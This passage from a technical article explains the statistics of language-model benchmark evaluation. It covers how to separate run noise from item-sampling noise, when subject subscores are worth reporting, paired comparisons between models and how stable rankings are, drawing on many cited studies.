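In the worked example, one run would give $I + E = 0.14$ but not the separate values of $I$ and $E$. The retest reliability of a ten-item subscale could then be anywhere from 0.42, if the 0.14 were all run noise, to 1, if none of it were. For the 100-item total, the range is only 0.88 to 1. A single run can therefore be enough to show that a long test is reliable, but it gives very little information about the reliability of a subscale and almost none about that of an item. The lower end of each range equals the reliability for new items. Cronbach's alpha, the usual coefficient for a test taken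 once, estimates the same quantity, so it is a rough lower bound on retest reliability.

With at least two runs, a tester can estimate the three parts in order:

1. For $E$, take the variance across runs for each model and item, dividing by $K-1$, and average these variances.
2. For $I$, average the runs for each model and item. Subtract the model's average and the item's average, then add back the overall average. Square what is left, add up the squares and divide by (models − 1) × (items − 1). The result estimates $I + E/K$, so subtract $E/K$.
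3. For $M$, take the variance of the models' overall averages and subtract $(I + E/K)/n$.

The subtraction of $E/K$ in the second step is easy to forget, and omitting it can cause large errors. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, tested a similar correction on pairs of models that had answered each of the 500 problems in MATH500 about 1,000 times. Without the correction, estimates from five answers per problem had a typical error of 70%, even with 2,000 resampled problems. Adding more problems can't fix this, because omitting the correction makes the estimate for every problem too high.

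Run noise should also be estimated from the results on each item rather than from the spread of the run totals. Wang simulated five runs of 100 items, each with a 50% chance of success, and found that estimates from the five totals had about 500 times the variance of estimates from the item results. The true standard deviation of a total is 5 points. An estimate from five totals could easily be anywhere between 1.7 and 8.3 points, while one from the item results would nearly always be between 4.8 and 5.2. The item method assumes that errors on different items are independent. If a slow server or a changed judge lowers scores across a whole run, the totals will vary more than the item results imply, so a large gap between the two estimates is a reason to check the logs.

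Wang's measurements also give an indication of how large $I$ is relative to $E$ on real benchmarks. When two models take the same items, the error from the choice of questions depends on $I$, and the error from rerunning depends on $E$. On MATH500, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half of that from rerunning, so $I$ was less than a quarter of $E$. For two versions of a model trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified, it was about one sixth, so $I$ was about a thirty-sixth of $E$. All of these comparisons used benchmarks with correct answers, and most were between models of similar accuracy. In the worked example, $I$ is 40% of $E$, which is high by comparison.

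The split between run noise and noise from the choice of questions also depends on the temperature. On CRUXEval, a benchmark about predicting what short programs do, Wang found that run noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and noise from the choice of questions was larger at 0.2. The total hardly changed, so lowering the temperature had mostly turned run noise into stable differences between models on particular items.

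If the same thing happened in the worked example, so that $I$ became 0.10 and $E$ became 0.04, the retest reliability of a ten-item subscale would rise from 0.58 to 0.83. Its reliability for new items would stay at 0.42. Lowering the temperature can therefore raise retest reliability without making the test any better at ranking models on other questions.

The repeats also have to include the step whose noise the tester wants to measure. In Anand's study, the judges scored each answer three times, but each system appears to have answered each MT-Bench question only once. If so, the repeats measure only the judges' run noise. Variation between a system's own answers is still counted in the system-by-item figure of 0.286, so the true $I$ could be considerably smaller. At first the repeats missed almost all of the judges' noise too, because a cache returned stored replies for 99.8% of the repeated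 judgments, and the estimate of $E$ came out as zero.

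## Scoring subscales and categories

Many benchmarks sort their questions into subjects and publish a score for each one. These scores can be much less reliable than the total. In the worked example, a ten-item subscale had a retest reliability of only 0.58 on one run, against 0.91 for the whole test, so a low chemistry score may not mean that a model is weak in chemistry. If the models that do well in chemistry also do well in everything else, a model's total score may be a better guide to its chemistry ability than its chemistry score.

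### Haberman's test

Haberman (2008), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, proposed guidelines for deciding when to report a subscale. The central rule is to report it only if the subscale score predicts its own true score better than the total does. Both predictions start from the average and move only part of the way toward what the test-taker's result suggests. If $s$ is the subscale score, $x$ the total, $\rho_s$ the subscale's reliability, and a bar marks an average over test-takers, the two predictions are

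$$\bar{s} + \rho_s(s - \bar{s}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \bar{s} + c\,(x - \bar{x})$$

where $c$ depends on the standard deviations, the reliabilities and the correlations between subscales. The measure of accuracy is the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE), which is the share of the squared error that a prediction removes compared with guessing the average for everyone. For the subscale's own score it equals the reliability. For the total it is

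$$\text{PRMSE}_x = \rho^2(s_T, x_T)\;\rho_x$$

which is the squared correlation between the true subscale score and the true total, multiplied by the total's reliability.

Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, applied the rule to a test for future primary school teachers, with 30 questions in each of four subjects. A made-up candidate scores 12 in mathematics, where the average is 19.4, but her total of 75 is close to the average of 78.6. Her mathematics score gives an estimate of 13.1 for her true mathematics score, while her total gives 18.3. Comparing the accuracy of the two estimates shows which one to prefer.

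| Subject | Accuracy of the subscale score | Accuracy of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Language arts | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Social studies | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Science | 0.72 | 0.79 |

Of the four subjects, only mathematics passes. For the other three, such as science, the total score is a better measure of a candidate's ability in the subject than the subject score.

Even a long subscale may not be worth reporting. Sinharay and colleagues also use a fifth-grade test with 55 vocabulary items (reliability 0.85) and 18 comprehension items (reliability 0.59). The total score has a reliability of 0.87 and predicts the true vocabulary and comprehension scores with accuracies of 0.87 and 0.78. Both accuracies are higher than the corresponding subscale's reliability, so neither subscale is worth reporting. The observed subscale scores correlate at 0.65, and dividing by $\sqrt{0.85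 \times 0.59}$ to correct for noise gives a correlation of 0.92 between the true scores.

A survey by Sinharay, described in the module, applied the rule to 25 tests in use and found that 16 had no subscale worth reporting. His simulations suggest that a subscale needs about 20 items and a noise-corrected correlation with the other subscales below about 0.85. Personality questionnaires can use fewer items per subscale because each facet is much narrower than a school subject. One such questionnaire has 30 eight-item facets with an average reliability of 0.75.

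### Why profiles are the weakest claims

"Stronger in chemistry than in physics" is a claim about a difference between two scores. The difference contains the errors of both, but it has lost whatever the two true scores had in common. Suppose both subscales have a variance of 1 and a correlation of $r$, their average reliability is $\bar\rho$, and their errors are independent. The difference then has a variance of $2(1-r)$, of which $2(1-\bar\rho)$ is error, so its reliability is

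$$\rho_D = \frac{\bar\rho - r}{1 - r}$$

If two subscales each have a reliability of 0.95 and correlate at 0.90, the difference between them has a reliability of $0.05/0.10 = 0.50$. Suppose the subscales are chemistry and physics, and scores on each have a standard deviation of 10 points across models. A model's chemistry lead over physics then has a standard deviation of 4.5 points, and the error in that lead has a standard deviation of 3.2 points. To pass the usual 95% threshold, the lead would have to differ from the average model's lead by about 6.2 points, which would happen for roughly one model in six.

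High correlations between subscales are normal for language models. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 4,272 models on 56 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge. The median correlation between two subjects' scores was 0.916. At that correlation, the two scores need an average reliability of 0.975 for the difference between them to have a reliability of even 0.70.

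Sinharay and colleagues tested whether score profiles repeat by dividing the mathematics and science questions of the teachers' test into three matched forms, each with ten questions per subject. Of the 384 people who scored 8 in mathematics and 4 in science on the first form, 68% did better in mathematics again on the second. By the published counts, 16% tied and 15% did better in science. The opposite profile was less stable. Of the 373 people who scored 5 in mathematics and 7 in science, only 49% did better in science on the second form. The mathematics questions were somewhat easier on average, which made the first profile more likely to repeat and the second less likely.

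The same data illustrate Haberman's rule. Science scores on the first form correlated at 0.42 with science scores on the second form, but at 0.50 with total scores on that form.

A retest on the same items is a weaker check than these matched forms, and it can make a profile look real when it isn't. The models in the worked example have no subject strengths, only a general ability and particular questions that suit them. The table applies both formulas to the example's ten-item subscales, first for stability on the same items and then on new ones.

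| Items | Runs averaged | Accuracy of the subscale score | Accuracy of the total | Reliability of a difference between two subscales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 1 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| Same | 5 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| New | 1 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0 |
| New | 5 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0 |

With five runs of the same items, the subscale passes Haberman's test and the profile is fairly repeatable. But the chemistry score describes only the ten questions used, and the model's apparent strength in chemistry would disappear on ten new ones. Anyone making a claim about chemistry should therefore compute the reliabilities from different sets of items, for example by splitting each subject's questions into halves, and use the retest only to estimate how much of the error is run noise.

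### Eight subjects in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions in eight subject groups. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) asked whether the groups measure different abilities. They gave 37 models the 513 multiple-choice questions that need no image and kept the 29 models with usable answers to at least 95% of them. All 29 failed the same 85 questions, which left 428 that could distinguish between the models.

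Each model answered each question once, at a temperature of 0 where the provider allowed it, so the study contains no retest. Its split-half reliability is 0.96. Because the halves contain different questions, this figure is a rough lower bound on the retest reliability of the total score, as Cronbach's alpha is. We can't tell from it how much of the remaining 4% of the variance is run noise.

To test whether models have abilities specific to each subject, Sharma and colleagues treated each question as a list of 29 results, one per model, and found the three main directions in which these lists vary. If models had such abilities, questions from the same subject would lie close together. Subject labels explained 3.5% of the variance in those directions, but labels explain some variance by chance in any small sample. In simulated data where every model had a single ability, they explained 3.1%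 on average, and more than 4.2% in only 5% of the datasets.

The study also used three other measures. Sharma and colleagues ran further simulations in which each model had two or three abilities, each governing a group of subjects, and recorded how often each measure detected more than one ability. The last column of the table gives this detection rate for abilities that correlate at 0.8.

| Measure | Observed | Average with a single ability | Detection rate |
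|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by subject labels | 3.5% | 3.1% | 79% |
| Extra similarity of questions within a subject (in standard deviations) | 0.016 | 0.006 | 55–72% |
| Lowest correlation of a subject's ability estimate with the overall estimate | 0.81 | 0.82 | 17–21% |
| Median rank correlation between two subjects' scores | 0.43 | 0.68 | 26–31% |

The first measure would almost always have detected separate abilities that correlate at 0.7 or less, so clearly separate groups of subjects are unlikely. It would have missed abilities that correlate at 0.9 about two times in three. The third measure is less sensitive and would usually have missed abilities that correlate at 0.8, but it would have detected those that correlate at 0.5 about three quarters of the time or more. Its value of 0.81 is close to the average that a single ability produces in a sample of this size.

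By contrast, the fourth measure suggests more than one ability. Models' ranks changed between subjects more than a single ability predicts, and only 0.6% of the single-ability datasets had a value as low as 0.43. In the simulations, such a value was typical of abilities that correlate at 0.5 to 0.6. The first measure would have detected such abilities nearly every time, so the two results together don't fit any of the simulated arrangements. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the subject labels don't support claims of distinct capabilities, although small differences remain possible. That conclusion is fair, but the unexplained changes in rank are a reason not to treat the eight subjects as interchangeable.

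A rough version of Haberman's test leads to a similar practical conclusion. If all questions were equally informative, the Spearman–Brown formula and the overall reliability of 0.96 would imply reliabilities of 0.50 for the 18 engineering questions and 0.81 for the 78 mathematics questions. The engineering score would then be worth reporting only if true engineering scores had a correlation below about 0.72 with true total scores. For mathematics, the limit would be about 0.92. The engineering score is probably less reliable than this estimate, because its questions separated strong from weak models less well than those of any other subject.

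The study's other finding concerns precision, which depends on how able the model is. Sharma and colleagues fitted a model from item response theory, in which the chance $P_j$ of answering question $j$ correctly rises with ability $\theta$, at a rate set by the question's discrimination $a_j$. The precision at a given ability is the sum

$$I(\theta) = \sum_j a_j^2\,P_j(\theta)\,[1 - P_j(\theta)]$$

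and the standard error of the ability estimate is $1/\sqrt{I(\theta)}$. A question contributes most for models with an even chance of getting it right. Precision peaked at $\theta = -0.35$, near the top of the range that held the middle 80% of the models (−1.14 to −0.26). It dropped sharply above $\theta = 0$, where only the two or three strongest models were. An overall reliability of 0.96 therefore doesn't mean that the test can rank the leaders. The exact position of the peak is uncertain, since it moved when the researchers refitted the model from different random starting points. And the 85 excluded questions might still separate stronger models than these 29.

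### Low reliability from noise or from little spread

Two studies repeated only the last step of a measurement, the scoring. Both had language models rescore a fixed set of conversations, so neither includes the variation that would come from generating the conversations again.

*CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models in Chinese and English, each in 500 conversations of 20 turns with a simulated user who wanted company or emotional support. A judge rated ten capabilities from 1 to 10, then rated the same conversations again. The rank correlation between the two overall rankings was 0.996 in Chinese and 0.953 in English. For eight of the ten capabilities, the correlation was at least 0.93. The other two were positive resonance (responding well to good news), at 0.829, and calibrated challenge (disagreeing when that helps), at 0.863. Generating the conversations cost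 \$736 in Chinese and \$675 in English, so a full retest with new conversations would have been affordable.

Liu and colleagues call positive resonance and calibrated challenge more subjective. The rankings on these two capabilities may also have repeated less well because the models differ little on them, or because the averages rest on few conversations. In the English scores, 16 of the 28 models lie within 0.4 points of each other on positive resonance, and 15 do on calibrated challenge. However, small differences between models can't be the full explanation, because 16 models lie within about 0.2 points of each other on boundaries and safety, where the ranking repeated at 0.93 or better.

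The number of conversations is a more plausible explanation. The judge scored safety in nearly all 500 conversations per model, but positive resonance in only 96 to 190 and calibrated challenge in only 32 to 147. If each conversation is equally noisy, an average over 32 to 147 conversations has about two to four times the error of an average over 500. Safety judgments may also be inherently more consistent, and the published figures don't separate the two effects.

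In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026), four models scored 18 simulated counseling sessions in Japanese three times each, on five scales, each from 1 to 5. The single-run ICC here measures how well one run tells the sessions apart. The four models had ICCs of 0.85 to 0.96 on cultivating change talk (encouraging the client's own reasons to change), but only 0.33 to 0.66 on softening sustain talk (responding to the client's reasons not to change).

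The standard error of measurement shows whether the scores themselves were less steady. The table gives it as each evaluator's spread, calculated from the published means and standard deviations, multiplied by $\sqrt{1 - \text{ICC}}$ for the lowest and highest ICC on that scale.

| Evaluator | Change talk: SD of scores | Change talk: error of one run | Sustain talk: SD of scores | Sustain talk: error of one run |
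|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.35 | 0.07–0.13 | 0.32 | 0.19–0.27 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.09 | 0.22–0.42 | 0.34 | 0.20–0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.63 | 0.13–0.24 | 0.30 | 0.17–0.24 |
| Fable 5 | 0.71 | 0.14–0.28 | 0.26 | 0.15–0.21 |

For Gemini, Claude and Fable, the error was about the same size on both scales. Their ICCs fell mainly because they gave nearly all the sessions similar marks for sustain talk. GPT-5.5's scores, however, were spread about equally on both scales, so its lower ICC must come from noisier scoring.

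Gemini's overall rating shows even more clearly how a narrow spread of scores can lower the ICC. It had an ICC of 0.51, compared with at least 0.90 for Gemini's partnership rating, even though it was the steadier of the two, with an error of about 0.15 points against at least 0.3. Its ICC was lower because nearly all the overall ratings were close to 5.

Sustain talk scores varied little because the simulated clients hardly resisted, which left the counselors little to soften. Human experts couldn't tell the sessions apart on this scale either, with a single-rater reliability of 0.03. More runs would reduce the scale's error, but making it informative would take sessions with more reluctant clients. All of these ICCs are also imprecise because there were only 18 sessions. The 95% interval for Gemini's ICC of 0.51 runs from 0.24 to 0.76.

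### Borrowing strength instead of dropping subscales

A subscale that fails Haberman's test can still contain some information that the total lacks. Sinharay and colleagues therefore suggest combining the two:

$$\bar{s} + a(s - \bar{s}) + b(x - \bar{x})$$

For mathematics on the teachers' test, $a$ is 0.62 and $b$ is 0.11. The candidate with 12 in mathematics gets an estimate of 14.4, between the 13.1 from her subscale score and the 18.3 from her total. The combined estimates have accuracies of 0.80, 0.87, 0.79 and 0.83 in the four subjects, higher than those of both the subscale score and the total in every subject. Even the three subjects that failed the test can be reported in this form.

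Xie and colleagues developed a version for benchmarks. Their data, from an archive of the Open LLM Leaderboard, cover 13,232 MMLU items, with 91 to 1,534 per subject. The method estimates a separate ability for each model in each subject and penalizes abilities that depart from a common ordering of the models. With no penalty, each subject is estimated independently, so the estimates for subjects with few items are noisy. An infinite penalty removes that noise but also any real specialization, because it forces all subjects to share one ordering. They chose a strength between these extremes by cross-validation, checking how well the fitted abilities predicted answers left out of the fit.

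In simulated data with 100 models and 18 subjects of 50 to 100 items, the penalized estimates were clearly closer to the true subject abilities than separate estimates were, at every level of difference between subjects tested. Full pooling was as accurate as the penalized estimates when the subjects were very similar, but less accurate once they differed moderately.

On the real data, the model rankings for most subjects were almost identical to the ranking by common ability, with rank correlations above 0.98 for many subjects in psychology, history, medicine and law. The correlation was only 0.44 for college mathematics, 0.70 for global facts and 0.85 for abstract algebra. Forcing all subjects into one ordering also pushed 271 models down by more than 1,000 places in the overall ranking. The mathematical subjects would be the first candidates for separate reporting in MMLU.

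The evidence that borrowing makes the real MMLU scores more accurate is indirect, however. Xie and colleagues also prove a bound on the error, which for subject $t$ is of the order of

$$\min\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\min(N, J)}} + h,\;\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\min(N, J_t)}}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of models, $J$ is the total number of items across all subjects, and $J_t$ is the number in subject $t$. The first term is the error with full pooling, and the second is the error with no pooling. The quantity $h$ is how far the most unusual subject departs from the common ordering. For the smallest MMLU subject, the second term is about 0.10, while the estimated departure of college mathematics is 0.75. With an $h$ that large, the bound guarantees no improvement over separate scoring, even for ordinary subjects. The evidence for an improvement therefore comes from the simulations, in which no subject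 departed by more than about 0.5.

The leaderboard data also contain no repeats. College mathematics may order the models differently because some of them are better at mathematics, or because of noise and a few peculiar questions. A direct check, based on Sinharay's matched forms, would be to compute the borrowed scores from half of each subject's questions and test whether they predict the raw scores on the other half better than the first half's raw scores do.

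Borrowing information from other categories pulls a model's unusually high category score toward its own total, so the estimate understates the strengths that a profile is supposed to reveal. Readers also need to know that a reported chemistry score depends partly on answers about law. Sinharay and colleagues suggest explaining such a score as a prediction of how the test-taker would do on another test of the same subject.

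Calculating the weights requires good estimates of the reliabilities and correlations, which are easier to get from 4,272 models than from 29. With few models, the two accuracies in Haberman's test are also uncertain, and a subscale may pass or fail by chance. Sinharay (2019) shows how to use standard significance tests to decide whether a subscale adds anything. A simpler remedy for a small study is to merge related subjects before looking at the results. A single physics score from 40 questions is more likely to pass than separate theory and applications scores from 20 questions each.

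## Whole-benchmark scores and rankings

A model's total score is usually much steadier than its subject scores, because it averages over more items. If $E$ is the average item variance, one run of $n$ items has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{E}{n}}$$

With $E = 0.10$, as in the worked example, the noise is 5.8 points on 30 items and 1.4 on 500. Halving the noise takes four times as many items. A ranking is harder to stabilize than a score, because two models one point apart can change places even when neither score moves much.

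### How the noise shrinks with length

The small mathematics benchmarks that were popular in early 2025 are at the noisy end of this range. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters with 20 seeds each. A model's accuracy varied by up to 15 points on AIME'24, which has 30 problems, and by up to 13 points on AMC'23, which has 40. The paper also describes the variation as a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, but 15 is too high, since even a model with a 50% chance of solving each of the 30 problems would have a standard deviation of only 9.1 points. Fifteen points is plausible as the gap between the best and worst of 20 runs, which averages 3.7 standard deviations for normally distributed scores.

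A second set of results from the same paper provides a check on the formula. It covers ten versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the original and nine that other developers had trained further. Their typical standard deviation was 5.4 points on AIME'24 and 0.95 points on the 500 problems of MATH500. The difference in length alone would make the first about four times the second, but it was nearly six times as large. The models got about 85% of MATH500 right, so the outcome was uncertain for a smaller share of its problems.

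With a standard deviation of 5.4 points per run, two averages of ten runs have to differ by almost 5 points to be significant at the usual 95% level. The developers of Open-RS1, one of the nine retrained versions, had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several benchmarks. Over ten seeds on the 30-item AIME'24, Open-RS1 averaged 28.9% and the model before retraining averaged 28.7%. These models are long superseded, but the same arithmetic applies to any 30-item test.

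When Microsoft evaluated its Phi-4-reasoning models in 2025, two five-run averages on AIME 2025, which also has 30 problems, could differ by 5 to 10 points, so the developers averaged 50 runs. Single-run scores for Phi-4-reasoning had a standard deviation of 6.3 points. The standard error of an average is therefore 2.8 points with five runs and 0.9 with 50.

Agent benchmarks can have more tasks, but results on each task often vary more between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues ran 12 configurations of model, agent software and temperature ten times each on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. The standard deviation of a configuration's score ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, and the best and worst of its ten runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. The table converts the standard deviations from several studies into the two-run flip rates they imply, using $2n$ times the variance of the total score.

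| Test | Items | Runs per model | SD between runs, in points | Implied two-run flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24, ten small models (Hochlehnert and colleagues) | 30 | 10 | 5.4 | 18% |
| MATH500, the same models | 500 | 3 | 0.95 | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, median of 12 configurations (Bjarnason and colleagues) | 500 | 10 | 1.5 | 23% |
| Particle physics tasks, ten models (*HEPToolBench 1.2*) | 28 | 5 | 3.4 | 6% |

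The physics benchmark is slightly shorter than AIME'24, but its scores vary much less between runs because 231 of its 280 combinations of model and task had the same outcome in all five runs. The benchmark also gives partial credit, and the partial-credit score varied by only 1.3 points between runs, compared with 3.4 points for the share of tasks passed.

Partial credit may also explain a result in *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents. Over five runs, GLM-5.1's quality index averaged 67.3 out of 100 with a standard deviation of only 0.94, even though it passed 16 of the 32 scenarios on some runs and failed them on others. The index combines the pass/fail check with a judge's scores, which were steadier, and the pass/fail part accounted for 60.5% of the variance in the index.

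Repeated evaluations of a single model on several benchmarks also show the effect of benchmark length. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), two evaluations of one trained agent differed by 0.3 to 3.7 points on most benchmarks, but by about 11 points on one with 50 tasks. With an item variance of 0.10, two runs of 50 tasks would differ by at least that much about 8% of the time, so run-to-run variation could explain even this large gap.

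### Scores that rest on a few problems

Some scoring rules give a few items so much weight that adding up the number of items is misleading. Developers often report a model's Elo rating on Codeforces, a site that runs programming contests. An Elo rating expresses skill as odds of winning, and a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. To rate a model on one contest, testers find its rank $m$ among the human contestants, whose ratings are $r_i$, and solve for the rating $r$ that would be expected to produce that rank:

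$$m = \sum_i \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r - r_i)/400}}$$

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Elo Lies*, ran five models from 2025 three times each on the same eight contests. MiniMax-M2's average Elo rating was 1,832 on the first run, 1,503 on the second and 1,483 on the third. The first and third ratings differ by 349 points, a gap at which the Elo formula gives the higher-rated player an 88% chance of winning. DeepSeek v3.1's rating varied by 215 points, while Kimi K2's stayed between 1,919 and 1,948.

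The largest change in a single contest was 1,348 points, when DeepSeek v3.1 solved one problem in a contest of the hardest division on one run and none on another. In a contest that hard, solving one problem can move an entrant past much of the field. The change would shift an average over eight contests by about 170 points. Elo ratings from so few contests are a poor way to compare models, and it would be useful to publish the number of problems solved with them.

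The extreme case is a benchmark with one task. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They scored the result by AUC, the chance that the program ranks a late flight above an on-time one. Six pairings of agent and model did the task 52 times each. The median standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, larger than the gap between the highest and lowest of the six averages, 0.0095. When they compared two pairings on three runs each, the weaker one scored higher 28% to 44% of the time.

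A larger model from the same family scored 0.0091 higher on average, a difference of 7.1 standard errors, but the smaller model still scored higher in 28% of comparisons between single runs. More runs can therefore establish a difference on one task very firmly, but they can't show that it holds on any other task.

### Run noise and item-sampling noise

Wang separates these two kinds of uncertainty with the law of total variance. If a model passes item $x$ with probability $p_x$ and its average accuracy is $\bar p$, the variance of a single pass/fail result splits into two parts:

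$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(p_x)}_{\text{between items}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{mean}\big[p_x(1-p_x)\big]}_{\text{between runs}}$$

Dividing the between-item and between-run variances by the number of items and taking the square root of each gives the error each contributes to the total score. Wang calls item-sampling noise "data noise" and run noise "prediction noise". In the invented test with 10 unsteady items out of 100, the variance is 0.185 between items and 0.025 between runs, for a total of 0.21. The error of 4.6 points therefore combines 4.3 points of item-sampling noise with 1.6 points of run noise.

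The spread of a few totals is a poor estimate of run noise, as Wang's simulation of five 100-item runs showed. Five totals provide only four independent deviations from their average, while the item results provide 400. In the MATH500 results above, the ten related models had standard deviations from 0.1 to 1.9 points, each estimated from three totals. If every model had a true standard deviation of 0.95 points, 95% of such estimates would still fall between about 0.15 and 1.8. The differences between the estimates are therefore almost no evidence that some of these models are more stable than others.

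Repeating runs helps more when run noise is large relative to item-sampling noise, and two studies seem to disagree about which is larger. Wang found that run noise usually exceeded item-sampling noise when he compared models at ordinary temperatures. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, five times with each of two prompts, mostly at a temperature of 0.3. On average, a model had the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems. For the median model, even unlimited runs would narrow the confidence interval by only 14%.

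The low temperature explains part of the difference, but the two studies also measure different things. Zhou and colleagues' 14% is for one model's accuracy on a wider pool of problems, so differences in difficulty add to the error. Wang compares two models on the same items, which cancels out difficulty. In the worked example, one model's score has an item variance of $D + I = 0.10$, the same as the run noise, so unlimited runs would narrow the error by 29%. The difference between two models has an item variance of $2I = 0.08$ and a run variance of $2E = 0.20$, so unlimited runs would narrow the error by 47%.

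Zhou and colleagues also measured the effect of a common mistake, treating five runs of 99 problems as 495 independent results. The resulting interval was about half the correct width for accuracy on new problems and about twice the correct width for accuracy on the same 99. Resampling whole problems, with all their runs, gives the correct interval for new problems. The interval for the same 99 can be calculated from the average variance between runs alone.

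### Comparing two models on the same items

Two models that take the same test can be compared item by item, and this paired comparison is usually more precise than comparing the totals as if they came from separate tests. The variance of the difference between models $A$ and $B$ is

$$\operatorname{Var}(A - B) = \operatorname{Var}(A) + \operatorname{Var}(B) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(A, B)$$

The covariance is large when the models tend to fail the same items. For one run of a pass/fail test, the standard error of the difference, in items, is roughly the square root of the number of items that only $A$ passed plus the number that only $B$ passed.

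Suppose $A$ passes 70 of 100 items and $B$ passes 78. If only $A$ passes 4 items and only $B$ passes 12, the standard error of the gap is $\sqrt{16} = 4$ items. The gap of eight items is then two standard errors, just above the 95% threshold. If the models' successes were unrelated, only $A$ would pass about 15 items and only $B$ about 23. The standard error would then be 6.2, and the same gap would be about 1.3 standard errors, well below the threshold.

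Wang's main example is HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The table shows how far apart the scores of two typical models near 50% accuracy must be for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Totals only, one run | 6 points | 11 points |
| Totals only, many runs averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
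| Paired by item, one run | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired by item, many runs averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing removes the effect of item difficulty and averaging removes run noise, so most of the gain comes from combining them.

Averaging also helped Wang distinguish two versions of one model on SWE-bench Verified. With one answer per issue, the difference in a paired comparison was 1.7 standard errors, below the usual threshold for statistical significance. Averaging the results over five consecutive training checkpoints raised it to 3.5 standard errors.

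On CRUXEval, averaging runs would help more at temperature 0.8, where run noise was the larger part of the total noise, than at 0.2. The similar totals at the two temperatures fit a wider pattern in Wang's data. For many benchmarks, the standard error of a paired difference from single runs is about the same as that of one model's score, $\sqrt{\bar p(1-\bar p)/n}$. Readers can therefore roughly check a published gap from only the accuracy and the number of items. For two models near 80% on 500 items, the standard error is 1.8 points, and a lead of less than about 3.5 points isn't significant.

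That rule fails when models score close to chance on a multiple-choice test. It also assumes that items are independent, but questions about the same text are not. All of Wang's data come from tests with correct answers, and he leaves open whether the same balance between the two kinds of noise holds elsewhere. Researchers should therefore check the rule before applying it to personality scores or refusal rates.

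### Steady scores and unsteady rankings

Whether two models keep their order depends on the gap between their true scores as well as on the noise. If both have a standard deviation of $s$ between runs and their true scores are $g$ apart, a single run of each puts them in the wrong order with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{-g}{\sqrt{2}\,s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table uses an average item variance of 0.10 again.

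| True gap | 30 items | 100 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 45% | 41% | 31% |
| 3 points | 36% | 25% | 7% |
| 5 points | 27% | 13% | 0.6% |
| 10 points | 11% | 1% | under 0.1% |

On 500 items, a score typically moves by 1.4 points, and two models a point apart rank in the wrong order in almost a third of comparisons. If eight models are spaced two points apart, each of the seven neighboring pairs has a 16% chance of being in the wrong order. A typical run would contain about one swap, although the overall ranking would be nearly right.

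*Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up programs, shows this pattern in eight agents run three times. The standard deviation of each agent's scores across runs ranged from 0.6 to 3.9 points. The same agents came first, second and last every time. The others swapped places only between third and fourth or among fifth, sixth and seventh, where average scores were within three points of each other. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on how many pairs keep their order, was 0.79 to 0.86 between runs, which means that two or three of the 28 pairs of agents changed order.

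Rank correlations are high in such cases because most pairs of models are far apart. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek report rank correlations of at least 0.995 on AIME 2025 and on Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents, but they also find that standard methods substantially underestimate the uncertainty in the scores. A high correlation for the whole list is weak evidence that the top model would stay first. Even with five runs and a paired comparison, Zhou and colleagues could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking at the 95% level, including the top three models.

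Scores can also change a lot while ranks hardly move. When Buchanan and colleagues repaired Terminal-Bench 2.0, the rank correlation between the old and new scores was 0.958, and no agent moved by more than three places. A change that helps most agents at once leaves most of the gaps between them intact, while run noise affects each agent separately.

Win rates show more directly how secure a lead is. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran 12 models and 10 reasoning strategies (procedures such as searching through several partial solutions) 30 times each on six tasks. All the strategies used GPT-4.1 Nano. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, the best strategy beat the runner-up in 77% of runs, and the best of the four models compared on that task beat the runner-up in 88%. If the scores are roughly normal, a 77% win rate means that the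 average gap between the two strategies is 0.74 standard deviations of the difference between their scores, and averaging five runs of each strategy would raise the win rate to about 95%.

The researchers also split the variance of the item results by source. Differences between tasks, systems and items, along with token use, explained about three quarters of it. Shifts shared by a whole run explained only 1.2% for strategies and 0.6% for models. The remaining quarter, which the researchers describe as unexplained by any factor they observed, would include ordinary run noise, because a model that changes its answer to one item on one run does not shift the whole run. Since the shared shifts are small, errors on different items are close to independent and will average out.

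### Three runs of eight models on AI4Math

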